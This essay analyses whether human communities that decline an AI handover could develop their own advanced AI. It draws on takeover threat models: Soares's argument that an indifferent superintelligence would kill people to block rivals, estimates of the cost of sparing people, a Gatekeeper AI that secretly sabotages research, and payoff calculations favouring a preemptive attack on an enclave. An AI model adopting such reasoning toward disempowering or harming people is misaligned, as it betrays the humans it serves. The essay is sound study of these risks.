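# Whether human enclaves could be allowed to develop their own advanced AI

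## What is a human enclave, and what would count as its own advanced AI?

In debates about AI's long-term future, a handover is the passing of most decisions and resources from humans to AI systems, either by choice or through gradual drift. An enclave is a self-governing human community that has declined the handover and has a protected territory or share of resources. The surrounding civilisation is the AI-run society around or beside the enclave that now holds most of the power. The question is whether the two could coexist only under a development limit, a rule against the enclave building AI, or the means to build it, beyond a stated level.

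No enclave of this kind exists, because no handover on this scale has happened. The evidence therefore consists of reasoning about what each side would want and comparisons with cases such as nuclear non-proliferation or peoples who gave up their armies. These comparisons can mislead where AI differs from nuclear weapons or armies.

### How a handover happens

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, focuses on people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People already delegate a great deal without losing this ability. Disempowerment becomes permanent once they have lost it and have no realistic way to get it back, which can happen even if the population stays large and prosperous.

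*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions. Humans hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to ruin them and rely on the systems not to do it. They hand over decisions when the systems decide on their own, or when a human still signs but in practice approves whatever the system recommends. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, an AI that formally answers to an American oversight committee negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee doesn't object, because every time it objected before, the AI explained why it was wrong.

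Readers of that draft found the distinction hard to pin down. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says shareholders have handed over trust to them. The same reader doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like a handover. If a handover happens at no particular moment, people in an enclave would have no clear point at which to refuse it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through small decisions that each seem sensible because they save time or money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) sets out a milder version, in which labour's share of the economy falls towards zero and people live comfortably on capital, redistribution or a basic income, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. A community that wanted to opt out would have to notice this and secure its land while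 it still had something to bargain with.

### Who welcomes successors, and who would decline

Some people look forward to this. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that humanity might produce "a worthy successor". Robot industries would keep people on Earth in a "long, comfortable retirement", under rules he also sketched, while intelligence without limits grew in space.

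Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial and reward), thinks succession is inevitable. He argues for this in four steps in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025): no government or shared outlook runs the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four but replied that the kind of change still matters, since the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. The fourth step is the threatening one for an enclave. If it holds without exception, a community that stays less intelligent than its neighbours will eventually lose its land, whether or not a limit is in place.

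But Sutton also wants change to be voluntary, and Sutton's talk abstract *The future of AI* opposes centralised control of people or AI based on fear or safety. Forcing a development limit on an unwilling enclave for its neighbours' safety looks a lot like such control. So welcoming AI successors doesn't by itself give someone an argument for the limit.

People who favour AI successors may leave more or less room for human enclaves, depending on why they favour them. *Alignment and Succession*, a critic's account, separates the view that humans should not steer the future from the view that a universe of AI minds, with no humans in it, could be better than ours. Someone who holds only the first view can easily grant humans a territory, but someone who thinks AI minds would make better use of the same matter and energy has less reason to. The research group Forethought (2026) published an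 argument that any handover should go to AIs that reflect deeply on ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these depart from current practice. That may guard against moral error, but the AIs could later change their view of the original settlement with the enclave.

The people who decline would do so for at least three reasons, and a development limit costs each group something different.

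Some enclaves would reject AI altogether. The Conversation's 2023 essay *It's time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces* argues for a right to "AI-free sanctuaries" so that people can keep their ability to acquire knowledge, experience things in their own way and make moral judgments for themselves. A limit on AI development would hardly affect daily life in a community founded on this idea, because the community would already have adopted a stricter one. But its members and their grandchildren would lose the freedom to change their minds.

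Others want strong AI under human command. They left wider society to keep that, and the limit would take it away. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults. In it, 17% said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 40% wanted development halted until it is proven safe and controllable. This is only a rough guide to how attitudes divide, because the institute campaigns for such restrictions and because people who want a halt until AI is safe don't necessarily want to build it themselves. Still, the larger group's objection is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds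 It, Everyone Dies*. They want humanity to build it someday, after a long delay spent understanding it. People who think this way might accept a limit that lasted a century, but not a permanent one.

A third kind of dissenter accepts AI as a tool, even a very powerful one built by someone else, and objects only to being ruled by it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who called the inference from superior knowledge to rightful authority the "expert/boss fallacy". An AI government might produce better results on every count and still lack the right to govern. Similar attitudes are already common. In the survey behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 72% of 5,154 American adults had used a major AI tool and 27% used one daily, but fewer than one in ten would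 let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. (The sample came from an online panel and was not random, and the survey had no question about secession.) These dissenters may care less about how strict a limit is than about who sets it. They could tolerate a severe rule that they negotiated and can reopen, yet object to a mild one imposed by the successors, because imposing it exercises the authority they reject.

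### Using, owning, modifying and developing

Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, including building better AI. A community can relate to such a system in several ways, and more than one of them could count as "having its own."

An enclave uses AI when it sends requests to a system that somebody else runs. The provider can refuse, raise the price or quietly change the system. An enclave owns AI when it holds the computers and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that nobody outside can switch it off. It modifies AI when it retrains a model or changes the model's aims, for instance by removing its refusal to help with weapons. It develops AI when it trains new systems or designs the methods and chips for doing so. With supplied AI, which outsiders build, run or can switch off, the enclave can use the system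 and perhaps choose some settings. An AI is fully the enclave's own when the enclave can keep it running and alter it without asking anyone.

Owning an AI system and developing one are easier to separate when the system is weak. Owning a pocket calculator doesn't help anyone build a better one. But advanced AI can by definition do AI research, so an enclave that owned a copy, with enough computing power and no restrictions on what it could ask the system to do, would already have most of what it needed to develop its own. Enforcing a rule that allowed ownership but banned development would require someone to monitor what the enclave did with the system every day.

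A community can also have a claim on AI that lies between use and ownership. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation about AI in cities, contrasts rights of access and protection with what it calls a power right, which is a community's authority to change the objectives of the AI systems that shape its life, to constrain them and to withdraw them from service. An enclave could hold such a right over AI supplied by others. It could then refuse a system and demand a different one, but it might still be unable to build a replacement if the supplier stopped providing AI.

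This matters mainly because AI is powerful and even a small population can use it. In 2026 a programmer can state a goal, let an AI write the software and accept nearly everything it proposes. Kokotajlo describes working this way with Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic. He adds that, judging by Anthropic's own security tests, the system could have planted vulnerabilities without the user noticing. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview about Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development by agreement. They report the view that AI frozen at today's level would still transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

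Plan A itself would pause at a higher level, AI that outperforms top human experts, in the mid-2030s. Rodriguez and Cox describe such systems as a workforce cheaper and faster than people, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. Suppose an enclave of 10,000 people began with one such AI worker each. At one doubling a year, and with enough chips and electricity, it would have about ten million after a decade. But a small territory is likely to lack both, and Rodriguez and Cox write in the same summary that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects in the open. AI could therefore give a small community abilities far out of proportion to its size, and the community could do harm with them even if it remained far behind its neighbours.

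### A ladder of possible limits

A development limit could range from a narrow ban to a total one. The table orders the possibilities by how much the enclave may still build for itself.

| Limit | What the enclave gives up | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Build whatever it can |
| Ban on weapons only | AI weapons, and the use of AI to design other weapons | Build advanced AI for any other purpose |
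| Ban on self-improving AI | AI that designs or trains better AI | Build strong AI that humans improve by their own work |
| Cap on capability | Any AI above a stated level | Build, own and modify weaker AI |
| Ban on all but supplied AI | All AI of its own | Use what outsiders build, run or can switch off |
| Ban on AI as such | All AI, including supplied AI | Live by human work and other technology |

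A ban on weapons leaves the most freedom, but it regulates purposes, which are hard to see from outside. A system that designs vaccines may also be able to design a pathogen. A ban on self-improvement runs into the difficulty about ownership, because any advanced AI could start improving itself. A cap on capability avoids this by keeping the enclave from having advanced AI at all, but somebody has to set the cap and maintain it. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's companion, argues that research would probably, given enough time, find much more efficient ways of making AI. If so, a cap on computing power would permit more dangerous systems every decade unless someone kept lowering it.

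Even a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) leaves some cases unclear. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes setting aside a whole galaxy for people who decline AI. It would ban AGI there, except for a warden AI whose only task inside the enclave is to enforce the ban. The warden would plausibly have to stay more capable than the inhabitants forever. The proposal leaves open whether people could add technological parts to their brains until those parts did most of the thinking, or copy a human mind into a computer. It suggests trusting the warden to interpret the ban well. That may be the only workable answer, but it gives the warden a good deal of discretion over what the inhabitants may become.

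A limit's place on the ladder doesn't determine how hard it is to live under. A sick person would probably rather live under a rule that allowed only supplied AI, with excellent medicine from abroad, than under a cap that allowed the enclave a mediocre system of its own. Someone who left to be independent might choose the mediocre system. Duration also matters, since any of these limits could expire after a fixed term. The galaxy proposal considers bans of 100 or 1,000 years as well as a permanent one.

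### Assurance and permission

The surrounding civilisation wants assurance that the enclave is not building anything dangerous. A promise provides little, because the community may later have new leaders, new grievances or a new discovery. Inspectors, meters on the power supply, an off switch held outside the enclave or a warden would provide more.

The enclave's members declined the handover so that they would not depend on the goodwill of AI systems, but each of those sources of evidence also gives outsiders power over them. An outside power that can switch off the hospitals' AI, or decide what counts as forbidden research, has leverage over the enclave even if it never uses it, which republican philosophers call domination.

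How much these demands conflict depends on who lives in the enclave. For people who want no AI, inspections are mostly an intrusion, since they never meant to build the machines inspectors are looking for. People who object to the successors' authority would find inspections harder to accept, because admitting inspectors concedes some of that authority, though they might tolerate it if they had a real say in the terms. For people who want advanced AI under human command, a cap low enough to reassure the neighbours would forbid the AI they want.

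## What do existing proposals for protected human communities say about AI inside them?

Writers were designing protected communities long before anyone expected a handover, and most gave little thought to what the inhabitants might build. The best-known designs come from a roboticist, a physicist, a political philosopher and two bloggers. None is a worked-out plan for an enclave. Robert Nozick, the philosopher, and Scott Alexander, one of the bloggers, made no rule about AI, so we have to infer their positions from what they let a central authority forbid.

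### Limits that people can leave behind

Moravec imagines an Earth, around 2050, on which robot companies do all the work and people live on the taxes the companies pay. Only humans vote. The companies obey laws people have built into their software, including "police" clauses that make law-abiding companies act together against any company that goes rogue, by refusing it services or by force. Moravec worries about people who acquire the machines' powers, so the built-in laws would also limit which powers a company may sell. He worries little about ordinary humans harming each other, because robots would serve as guards, detectives and doctors able to rebuild a victim from a digital recording.

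These laws bind only companies, so a person who replaced body and brain with robotic parts could become as dangerous as a rogue company without being subject to them. Moravec rejects both outlawing this change and simply allowing it. Some people would defy a ban in secret, with "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. Without a ban, transformed people with little accountability might trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

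Moravec's compromise lets people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants to go further must use an escape clause, which means giving up legal standing as a human, police protection, a subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom there, with no further help or hindrance from Earth. He adds that voters might let people hedge by sending one copy of themselves to space while another, altered to prefer staying, remains on Earth.

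The clause means that nobody has to stay limited, but the offer gets worse for later generations. In Moravec's account of later centuries, former humans and former companies compete in space, and one that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to be absorbed, with its matter and useful thoughts reorganised for someone else's purposes. He thinks this could routinely happen to people who wait too long to leave Earth, though a few might negotiate the terms in advance. The clause also applies only to individuals. A town that wanted to keep its land and build a superintelligence there could not, because Moravec considers freely growing superintelligence too dangerous for Earth.

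In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) describes a dozen possible futures, including one in which residents of human-only zones set their own limit on AI. These zones, home to a small fraction of people, exclude machines with general intelligence at or above the human level, as well as technologically enhanced organisms. Superintelligent AIs own most of the land in separate machine zones, and humans, robots and hybrids mix in other areas. The AIs' only law protects private property, including property owned by humans. Early on, groups of human owners banded together and forbade the sale of property in their zones to non-humans.

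In these zones, poverty is rare, most of today's diseases have cures, and residents copy whatever machine inventions they can understand. Residents chose to live there, so anyone who wants more can presumably move to a mixed zone.

Tegmark himself doubts that this would last. He sees no clear reason why AIs that need nothing from humans should respect human property for thousands of years. Even if they did, they could still acquire the land legally by encouraging residents to campaign for allowing sales. Some committed opponents of technology might sell a little land to save a sick child. A limit based on residents' agreement is easy to justify, but residents can be persuaded to give it up.

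### Wardens against rival AI

In another of Tegmark's scenarios, people build a superintelligence called the Gatekeeper, whose goal is to prevent anyone from creating a second one while interfering as little as necessary. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans are common, and people may become cyborgs. The Gatekeeper watches for attempts to build another superintelligence and first responds by spreading ideas in favour of human self-determination. If some researchers carry on, it discourages them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work, for instance by using nanotechnology to erase their findings from their brains and computers.

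The last step shows a problem with telling an AI to interfere as little as possible. Secretly deleting a memory may disrupt society less than an arrest and a trial, but a researcher who is arrested at least knows the rule exists and can argue against it. A Gatekeeper that minimised disruption could leave people believing they governed themselves when it had quietly blocked one line of research. Tegmark's imagined critics object instead that technological progress would stop forever. If spreading life through the cosmos takes superintelligence, humanity might never get beyond the Solar System, and the scenario has no way out for people who find that unacceptable.

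In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, a single AI runs the world and openly enforces a similar ban. It divides Earth into sectors, such as a religious sector for each faith and a traditional sector where people grow their own food. Sectors can have local rules, but universal rules apply everywhere, even in the Libertarian Sector, which has no local rules. The universal rules ban harming other people, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence. Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose permanent banishment from the sector instead of the punishment, but a person who wants to build a superintelligence has no sector to move to where it is allowed. Everyone has a bracelet or implant through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them.

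Humans, rather than an AI, could enforce limits on AI development. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of Tegmark's book, lists one future in which a human-led surveillance state bans certain AI research and another in which society returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. Both futures avoid superintelligence altogether, so humans in them would not have to deal with a stronger AI civilisation nearby.

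*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, by kh on the forum LessWrong, proposes an AGI-free galaxy whose residents would live under a warden AI. It asks people who intend to let AI improve itself rapidly, or "foom" in the forum's slang, to make sure that every living person can choose to move there. Those who move would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Nothing outside could affect them, and they would probably be unable to see what had happened elsewhere. One way to arrange this is to put the galaxy so far from everyone else that the expansion of the universe cuts off contact.

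A galaxy is a small request by kh's arithmetic. There are roughly ten reachable galaxies for each person alive, and kh would count it as a massive failure if anyone received less than a thousandth of an equal share. That minimum is a hundredth of a galaxy each, so a hundred people could pool their shares and have a galaxy to themselves.

The warden's job is very narrow. If the inhabitants wasted their resources, turned fascist, ran a vast torture operation or were about to wipe themselves out with engineered pathogens, neither the warden nor anyone outside would step in. kh considers giving the AIs a few more tasks, such as making death optional or supplying science textbooks, but is wary of each addition because it moves people further from the life they would have made without AI. The AIs might also guard a democratic system, but kh leaves open what they should do if the people want to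 change it.

kh gives two reasons for preferring a ban of 100 or 1,000 years. People might want AI after all once they had thought about it for longer, and a definition of "AI" would only have to make sense for that long. The second reason bears on the unsettled cases of brain augmentation and mind uploads. kh would like people to be able to become vastly more intelligent, provided they do it slowly and carefully, and doubts that anyone could write a ban in advance that permits this. Over a century the warden might have few such cases to judge.

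One objection is that the wardens might develop interests of their own and take most of the galaxy. kh answers that anyone who expects this shouldn't trust a self-improving AI with the rest of the universe either. That is a good reply to the enthusiasts kh is addressing, but it doesn't protect the inhabitants if the enthusiasts are wrong. kh thinks they are wrong, and puts the chance that everyone receives even the minimum share below 1%. kh means the proposal mostly as a test of whether people have thought through what they would be trusting an AI to do. A commenter worried that humanity would lose its unity by splitting into a million or more galaxies according to how much AI each person wanted.

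### One authority over many communities

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from the observation that people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. He imagines that each person can invent a world and its inhabitants, and that any inhabitant can leave to invent another. A world is stable if nobody in it wants to leave. The nearest real equivalent is a framework in which people found communities, join those that will admit them, and leave when they wish. A community can be as strict as its members like, and can share all property equally, restrict books or regulate sex, although a state could not legitimately impose such rules on everyone.

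Nozick's invented worlds affect each other only by attracting each other's members. Real communities can also attack one another, so he needs a central authority, mainly to stop communities from invading others or seizing their people and assets. The authority also settles disputes between communities and enforces each person's right to leave, but it may not exclude a community on the grounds that living there would be bad for its members. Somebody must also make sure that children learn what alternatives exist.

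Nozick's framework doesn't forbid a community to own a dangerous machine that it hasn't used against anyone. An enclave could therefore develop advanced AI until the authority judged that it threatened other people, and the framework doesn't settle how early the authority may make that judgement. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick argues that those who ban risky activities may owe compensation to the people they disadvantage. He says little about how to control an authority strong enough to do its job, and refers readers to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

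He is more definite that people can sign the freedom away only for themselves. He thinks they may bind themselves to almost anything, including slavery, but if everybody contracted out of the framework, it would start operating again when the next generation came of age. By the same reasoning, an enclave's founders could accept a development limit for themselves, but their consent wouldn't justify imposing it on their grandchildren, so a permanent warden would need some other justification.

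The political theorist Chandran Kukathas doubts that even Nozick's authority could stay as small as Nozick wants. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports his argument that a minimal state is a poor guardian of the framework, partly because the taxes it needs might stifle communities that produce little surplus. Finding hidden AI projects would presumably cost more than stopping invasions, and would require inspecting communities that had not harmed their neighbours.

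Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) has a similar structure but more detailed rules. A wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group large enough to start a colony. Christians, social-justice activists, capitalists and dieters each start one. The colonies form a united government, UniGov, which bans war between them and keeps a joint army to defeat any invader. UniGov also stops them from exporting unwanted culture, such as by broadcasting offensive media at a community that has rejected it or bringing televisions to people who want to live without technology. A UniGov representative teaches every child a class about the other communities. Anyone can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and a community that coerces people into staying loses its city.

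These rules would protect an enclave that wanted no AI, since its neighbours couldn't bring AI in. But another of UniGov's powers could threaten an enclave that wanted to build AI. If some communities emit so much carbon that the warming threatens to destroy others, UniGov orders them to stop and sends the army if they refuse, even if they haven't attacked anyone or meant any harm. UniGov could treat an AI project that endangered other islands the same way without making a new rule. But people can measure carbon and watch warming build up over decades, whereas UniGov might have to act against an AI project based on a disputed forecast.

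Alexander doesn't offer the archipelago as a practical plan. The real world has no large empty frontier, and he points out that Americans seldom move for political reasons, even though they are free to move between fifty states with different policies. An AI civilisation settling space could supply the frontier, but people would still have families, friends and property where they already lived.

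Ramsahoye (2026) writes in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* that some version of Nozick's idea is now close to a consensus view of a good future with AGI, at least among effective altruists, AI alignment researchers and people in related circles. He warns that it could fail in two ways. If borders are too open, one culture may spread until it has replaced all the others. If communities respond by sealing themselves off, their members can no longer leave, which he counts as a loss even if everyone starts in a society they like. The AGI-free galaxy runs the second risk by design. Its inhabitants would apparently have no way back and no way to learn what they had given up, and their children would never have had the choice.

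### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it rules out for residents | Who enforces it | What someone who wants more can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's human Earth | Growth beyond broad human bounds, robotic conversion, dangerous powers bought from companies | Robot companies, under laws that human voters make | Leave for space with a payment, giving up protection and rights on Earth |
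| Human-only zones | Machines at or above human level, enhanced organisms, land sales to non-humans | The residents, backed by the AIs' respect for property | Presumably move to a mixed zone |
| Benevolent dictator's sectors | Weapons, harm to others and a rival superintelligence, among other things | The ruling AI | Change sector, but the same bans apply |
| Gatekeeper | A second superintelligence | The Gatekeeper, secretly if need be | Nothing |
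| AGI-free galaxy | AGI, for 100 years, 1,000 years or forever | A warden AI | Choose a galaxy with different settings at the start, or wait if the ban is temporary |
| Nozick's framework | Invading or seizing others, blocking exit | A minimal central authority | Join or found another community |
| Archipelago | War, serious harm to other communities, unwanted cultural exports, blocking exit | UniGov and its army | Take a free ticket out, or gather support and found a new colony |

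### Why opposed values lead to a limit

Moravec and kh would both keep unlimited AI out of the place where humans live, and disagree mainly about who should grow more capable. Moravec looks forward to minds that outgrow humanity, but wants that growth to happen elsewhere so that it doesn't crush the people who stay behind. kh thinks it would be tragically wrong to let such minds replace people. kh would exclude even a harmless, highly capable AI because it might change people's circumstances so much that they no longer lived their own lives. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* and the notes posted with it, kh wants humanity to remain more capable than any AI by banning AGI and carefully improving itself.

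Nozick and Alexander want people to be able to live in many different ways. Neither objects to powerful technology as such, but this variety is possible only if no community can conquer the others, which requires a central power stronger than any of them. Tegmark's dictator bans weapons and rival AIs for much the same reason. Someone with a stronger AI might be able to destroy whatever an author wants to preserve, so authors who agree on little else have a reason to restrict who may build one.

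The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The writers didn't work independently. Alexander compares his archipelago to Nozick's utopia, and Tegmark draws on Moravec for his mixed zones. They were also describing imaginary worlds, so they could assume that enforcement works. More importantly, some of the limits on AI exist for the residents' sake. The owners in the human-only zones chose theirs, and kh offers the galaxy to people who want to live without AI. Neither example justifies a surrounding civilisation in restricting an enclave that wants to build AI. The civilisation would need a reason like Moravec's or UniGov's, that the enclave endangers others.

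### Whether any enclave may build what it likes

kh comes closest to saying yes. Instead of an AGI-free galaxy, kh would accept giving each person a galaxy to use however they want, which would presumably include building AI. That may be tolerable because the distances are so great. If the expansion of the universe keeps galaxies apart, nobody outside has much to fear from what happens within one.

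Moravec's emigrants can also build anything, but they lose Earth's protection and must survive among competitors that may eat them. In Tegmark's world of property rights, landowners who never adopted the human-only rule could apparently build what they liked on their own land. The AIs can safely allow this because their technology is too advanced for anyone else to challenge them. The residents would keep this freedom as long as the AIs held that lead and continued to respect property.

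An enclave on Earth that wanted both protection and freedom to build AI would do best under Nozick's or Alexander's proposal, since both forbid harm to others but don't prohibit any technology by name. The enclave could train its own AI, and a central authority couldn't object merely because the AI was bad for the people who lived there. But the authority would decide when a project had become a danger to the neighbours, and it would need enough force to stop the project. If an AI could improve faster than the authority could react, the authority would have to act earlier, while the enclave was still doing ordinary research.

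## Would a stronger AI civilisation have reason to fear a rival built in an enclave?

Stopping an enclave's AI project at the research stage is hard to defend unless the research could lead to something the surrounding civilisation couldn't handle. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that even a superintelligence has reason to worry about the people who made it, since they might make another. The enclave's research may therefore pose a threat even though the civilisation's AI systems are far ahead of anything the enclave could soon build.

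### Soares's argument

Soares asks what an AI would do with people if it were completely indifferent to them. Part of his answer concerns resources. Living things contain energy that an AI could burn, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect the light, Earth would freeze even if the AI left everyone on it alone. The argument about rivals is separate and goes roughly as follows:

1. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped them.
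2. People by themselves may be no match for a superintelligence, but their next superintelligence could be a problem for it.
3. The AI could make all its infrastructure robust against whatever people might build. It could also watch people and shut down their attempts, or it could kill them.
4. Watching has to succeed against people who are trying to get around it. Killing them is much easier than that, and probably easier than hardening all the infrastructure.
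5. An indifferent AI has no reason to prefer the harder course, so it kills them.

If all five steps hold, there are no enclaves, so an enclave can exist only if the last step fails, whether because the civilisation cares at least a little about people, has bound itself to spare them or gets something in return. The first four steps could still hold. Having ruled out killing, the civilisation would have to choose between hardening its infrastructure and watching the enclave. A development limit would make watching easier, because inspectors can look for a chip factory more easily than they can work out what a permitted factory's chips are for.

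The first step is weaker for an enclave than for the humanity Soares has in mind, which still has the researchers, data centres and chip factories that produced the first superintelligence. A few thousand people whose grandparents left these behind might need decades to rebuild that capacity. The second step is also open to doubt, because AI systems that can improve themselves should be better than people at building the next superintelligence. The enclave would be trying to overtake a competitor that does the same work faster. Soares says only that the new system "could in principle be a problem".

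### The price of sparing people and watching them

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. Most of the gain would come from expanding sooner, because keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down slightly. He thought the delay was more like a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. With so little to gain from killing people, an AI with even a very slight preference for keeping them alive would do so.

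Christiano also thought that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it to well below one in a billion. In reply to Soares's point about monitoring, another commenter argued that several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little energy compared with the food people eat. The commenter added that the police could also staff the human habitat and run its technical infrastructure, and that they would only be more copies of the well-defended machines used everywhere else.

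A civilisation made up of many AI systems presumably has to defend itself against its own members. If its defences work against them, they should also work against a weaker AI from an enclave, so hardening the infrastructure against that AI should take little extra effort.

Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AIs which had seized power would have some small motive to spare people, sufficient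 to stop industrial expansion from killing most of them. One reader accepted his reasoning but put the chance of AIs caring even a little at only 10–15%.

Most of these figures are estimates of what it would take to keep people alive, and a community can be kept alive without being free to build AI. The commenter's police would make the enclave safe for its neighbours by running its infrastructure and watching everyone in it. So the replies weaken the case for killing people much more than the case for limiting AI development.

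Nobody in the thread estimates how much power the police would use, so this is a rough calculation. If watching one person takes 10 kilowatts, about as much as a server with eight high-end AI chips draws, watching ten billion people would take 10¹⁴ watts. That is under a trillionth of the Sun's output, as the commenter said, but about five times the world's current energy use. The table repeats the calculation for an enclave of ten million people.

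| Energy the civilisation has | Share needed to watch ten billion people | Share needed to watch ten million people |
|---|---|---|
| Present world energy use, about 2 × 10¹³ watts | 500% | 0.5% |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 0.06% | Under a millionth |
| The Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | Under a trillionth | Under a thousandth of a trillionth |

At 10 kilowatts a head, watching everybody would therefore take more energy than the civilisation has at the start of an expansion, but only a small share of its energy late on. If the police used only about 100 watts each, roughly what a human body runs on, the early requirement would fall to 5% of present energy use. The civilisation could watch a single enclave even early on, but soon after a handover, people outside the enclave may also know how to build AI, and it would have to watch them too.

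The calculation covers only people, but a civilisation watching an enclave with advanced AI would have to watch the AI workers too. In the earlier example of 10,000 inhabitants with one AI worker each, yearly doubling produced about ten million workers in a decade. If each worker needed as much watching as a person, the power required would grow from 100 megawatts, about what a large data centre draws, to 100 gigawatts. The AI workers would also be about as clever as the systems watching them. A civilisation that wants to limit the resources it uses on watching therefore has a reason to start before the enclave has advanced AI, and to keep it from getting any.

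### How long catching up would take

A rival would have to nearly catch up with the civilisation before it could win, and how quickly it does so depends much more on growth rates than on the size of the lead. Suppose the civilisation is a thousand times as capable as the enclave, using computing power as a rough measure of capability. If both grow at the same rate, that ratio never changes. But if the enclave doubles every year and the civilisation every two years, the ratio halves every two years. Ten halvings reduce a thousand to about one, so the enclave catches up in about 20 years.

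In general, if the enclave doubles every *a* years and the civilisation every *b* years, where *a* is the shorter time, the enclave catches up after log₂(lead) ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*b*) years. Because this time depends on the logarithm of the lead, even a millionfold lead would last only about 40 years at the same growth rates. A lead lasts much longer when the growth rates are close. If the enclave doubled every 1.9 years and the civilisation every two, the enclave would need almost four centuries to overcome the thousandfold lead.

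An enclave the size of Lebanon might grow twice as fast as an AI civilisation for a while, but it would run short of energy before it caught up. Followers often grow faster than leaders, because they can copy what the leader had to discover and because doubling something small takes fewer resources. The leader might also slow down out of caution. But 20 yearly doublings would multiply the enclave's computing power by a million. If it started with 100 megawatts, it would then need 10¹⁴ watts, about fifty times the sunlight that falls on its territory. It would be using all its sunlight after some 14 years, when the AI civilisation still had about seven times as much computing power, and from then on it would fall further behind.

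More efficient methods would raise that ceiling, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect research to keep finding them. The civilisation could use the same methods, however, unless the enclave kept them secret. Once the civilisation has most of the Sun's output, an enclave confined to its own land has less than a hundred-trillionth as much energy to work with. At that stage a rule against expanding would keep it from drawing level, even if it could build whatever it liked at home. (It might still do harm without drawing level, through an accident or a cheap weapon.)

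The early years are more worrying because the civilisation's lead is smaller, it may not yet control much more energy than people do now, and many of the researchers who built the AI might join an enclave.

### Why the two sides might not be able to make a deal

Even if the enclave could catch up, the two sides need not fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that rational states nearly always have a settlement available that both would prefer to a destructive and risky war, because they can divide what the war would have destroyed. So anyone who thinks that two rational parties will fight has to explain why they can't agree on such a settlement.

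In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this model to AI and people. Two parties contest some resources. Each can take an agreed share or fight for everything, knowing that war will destroy a fraction of it. If the parties are equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.4 of the original total from fighting (0.5 × 0.8), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. Goldstein describes two main ways for this to fail. The parties may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal (the commitment problem).

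Goldstein's main example of a commitment problem is a shift in power. He worries about a case where people are stronger now but AI systems soon will be. After a handover the positions are reversed, because the AI civilisation is stronger and a human enclave might gain on it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to war. Suppose the resources at stake are worth 1 this decade and 1 the next, and whoever wins a war now takes both. The civilisation would have a 99% chance of winning today, and war would destroy a tenth of the resources' value whenever it happened. Fighting now is therefore worth about 1.78 to the civilisation (0.99 × 0.9 × 2). If it waits while the enclave builds advanced AI, suppose the two sides are evenly matched by the next decade. The enclave could then expect 0.45 from fighting (0.5 × 0.9), so it would insist on at least that much, leaving the civilisation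 at most 0.55 for that decade. Even if the enclave gave up everything this decade, the civilisation would get at most 1.55 overall, so it would do better to attack now.

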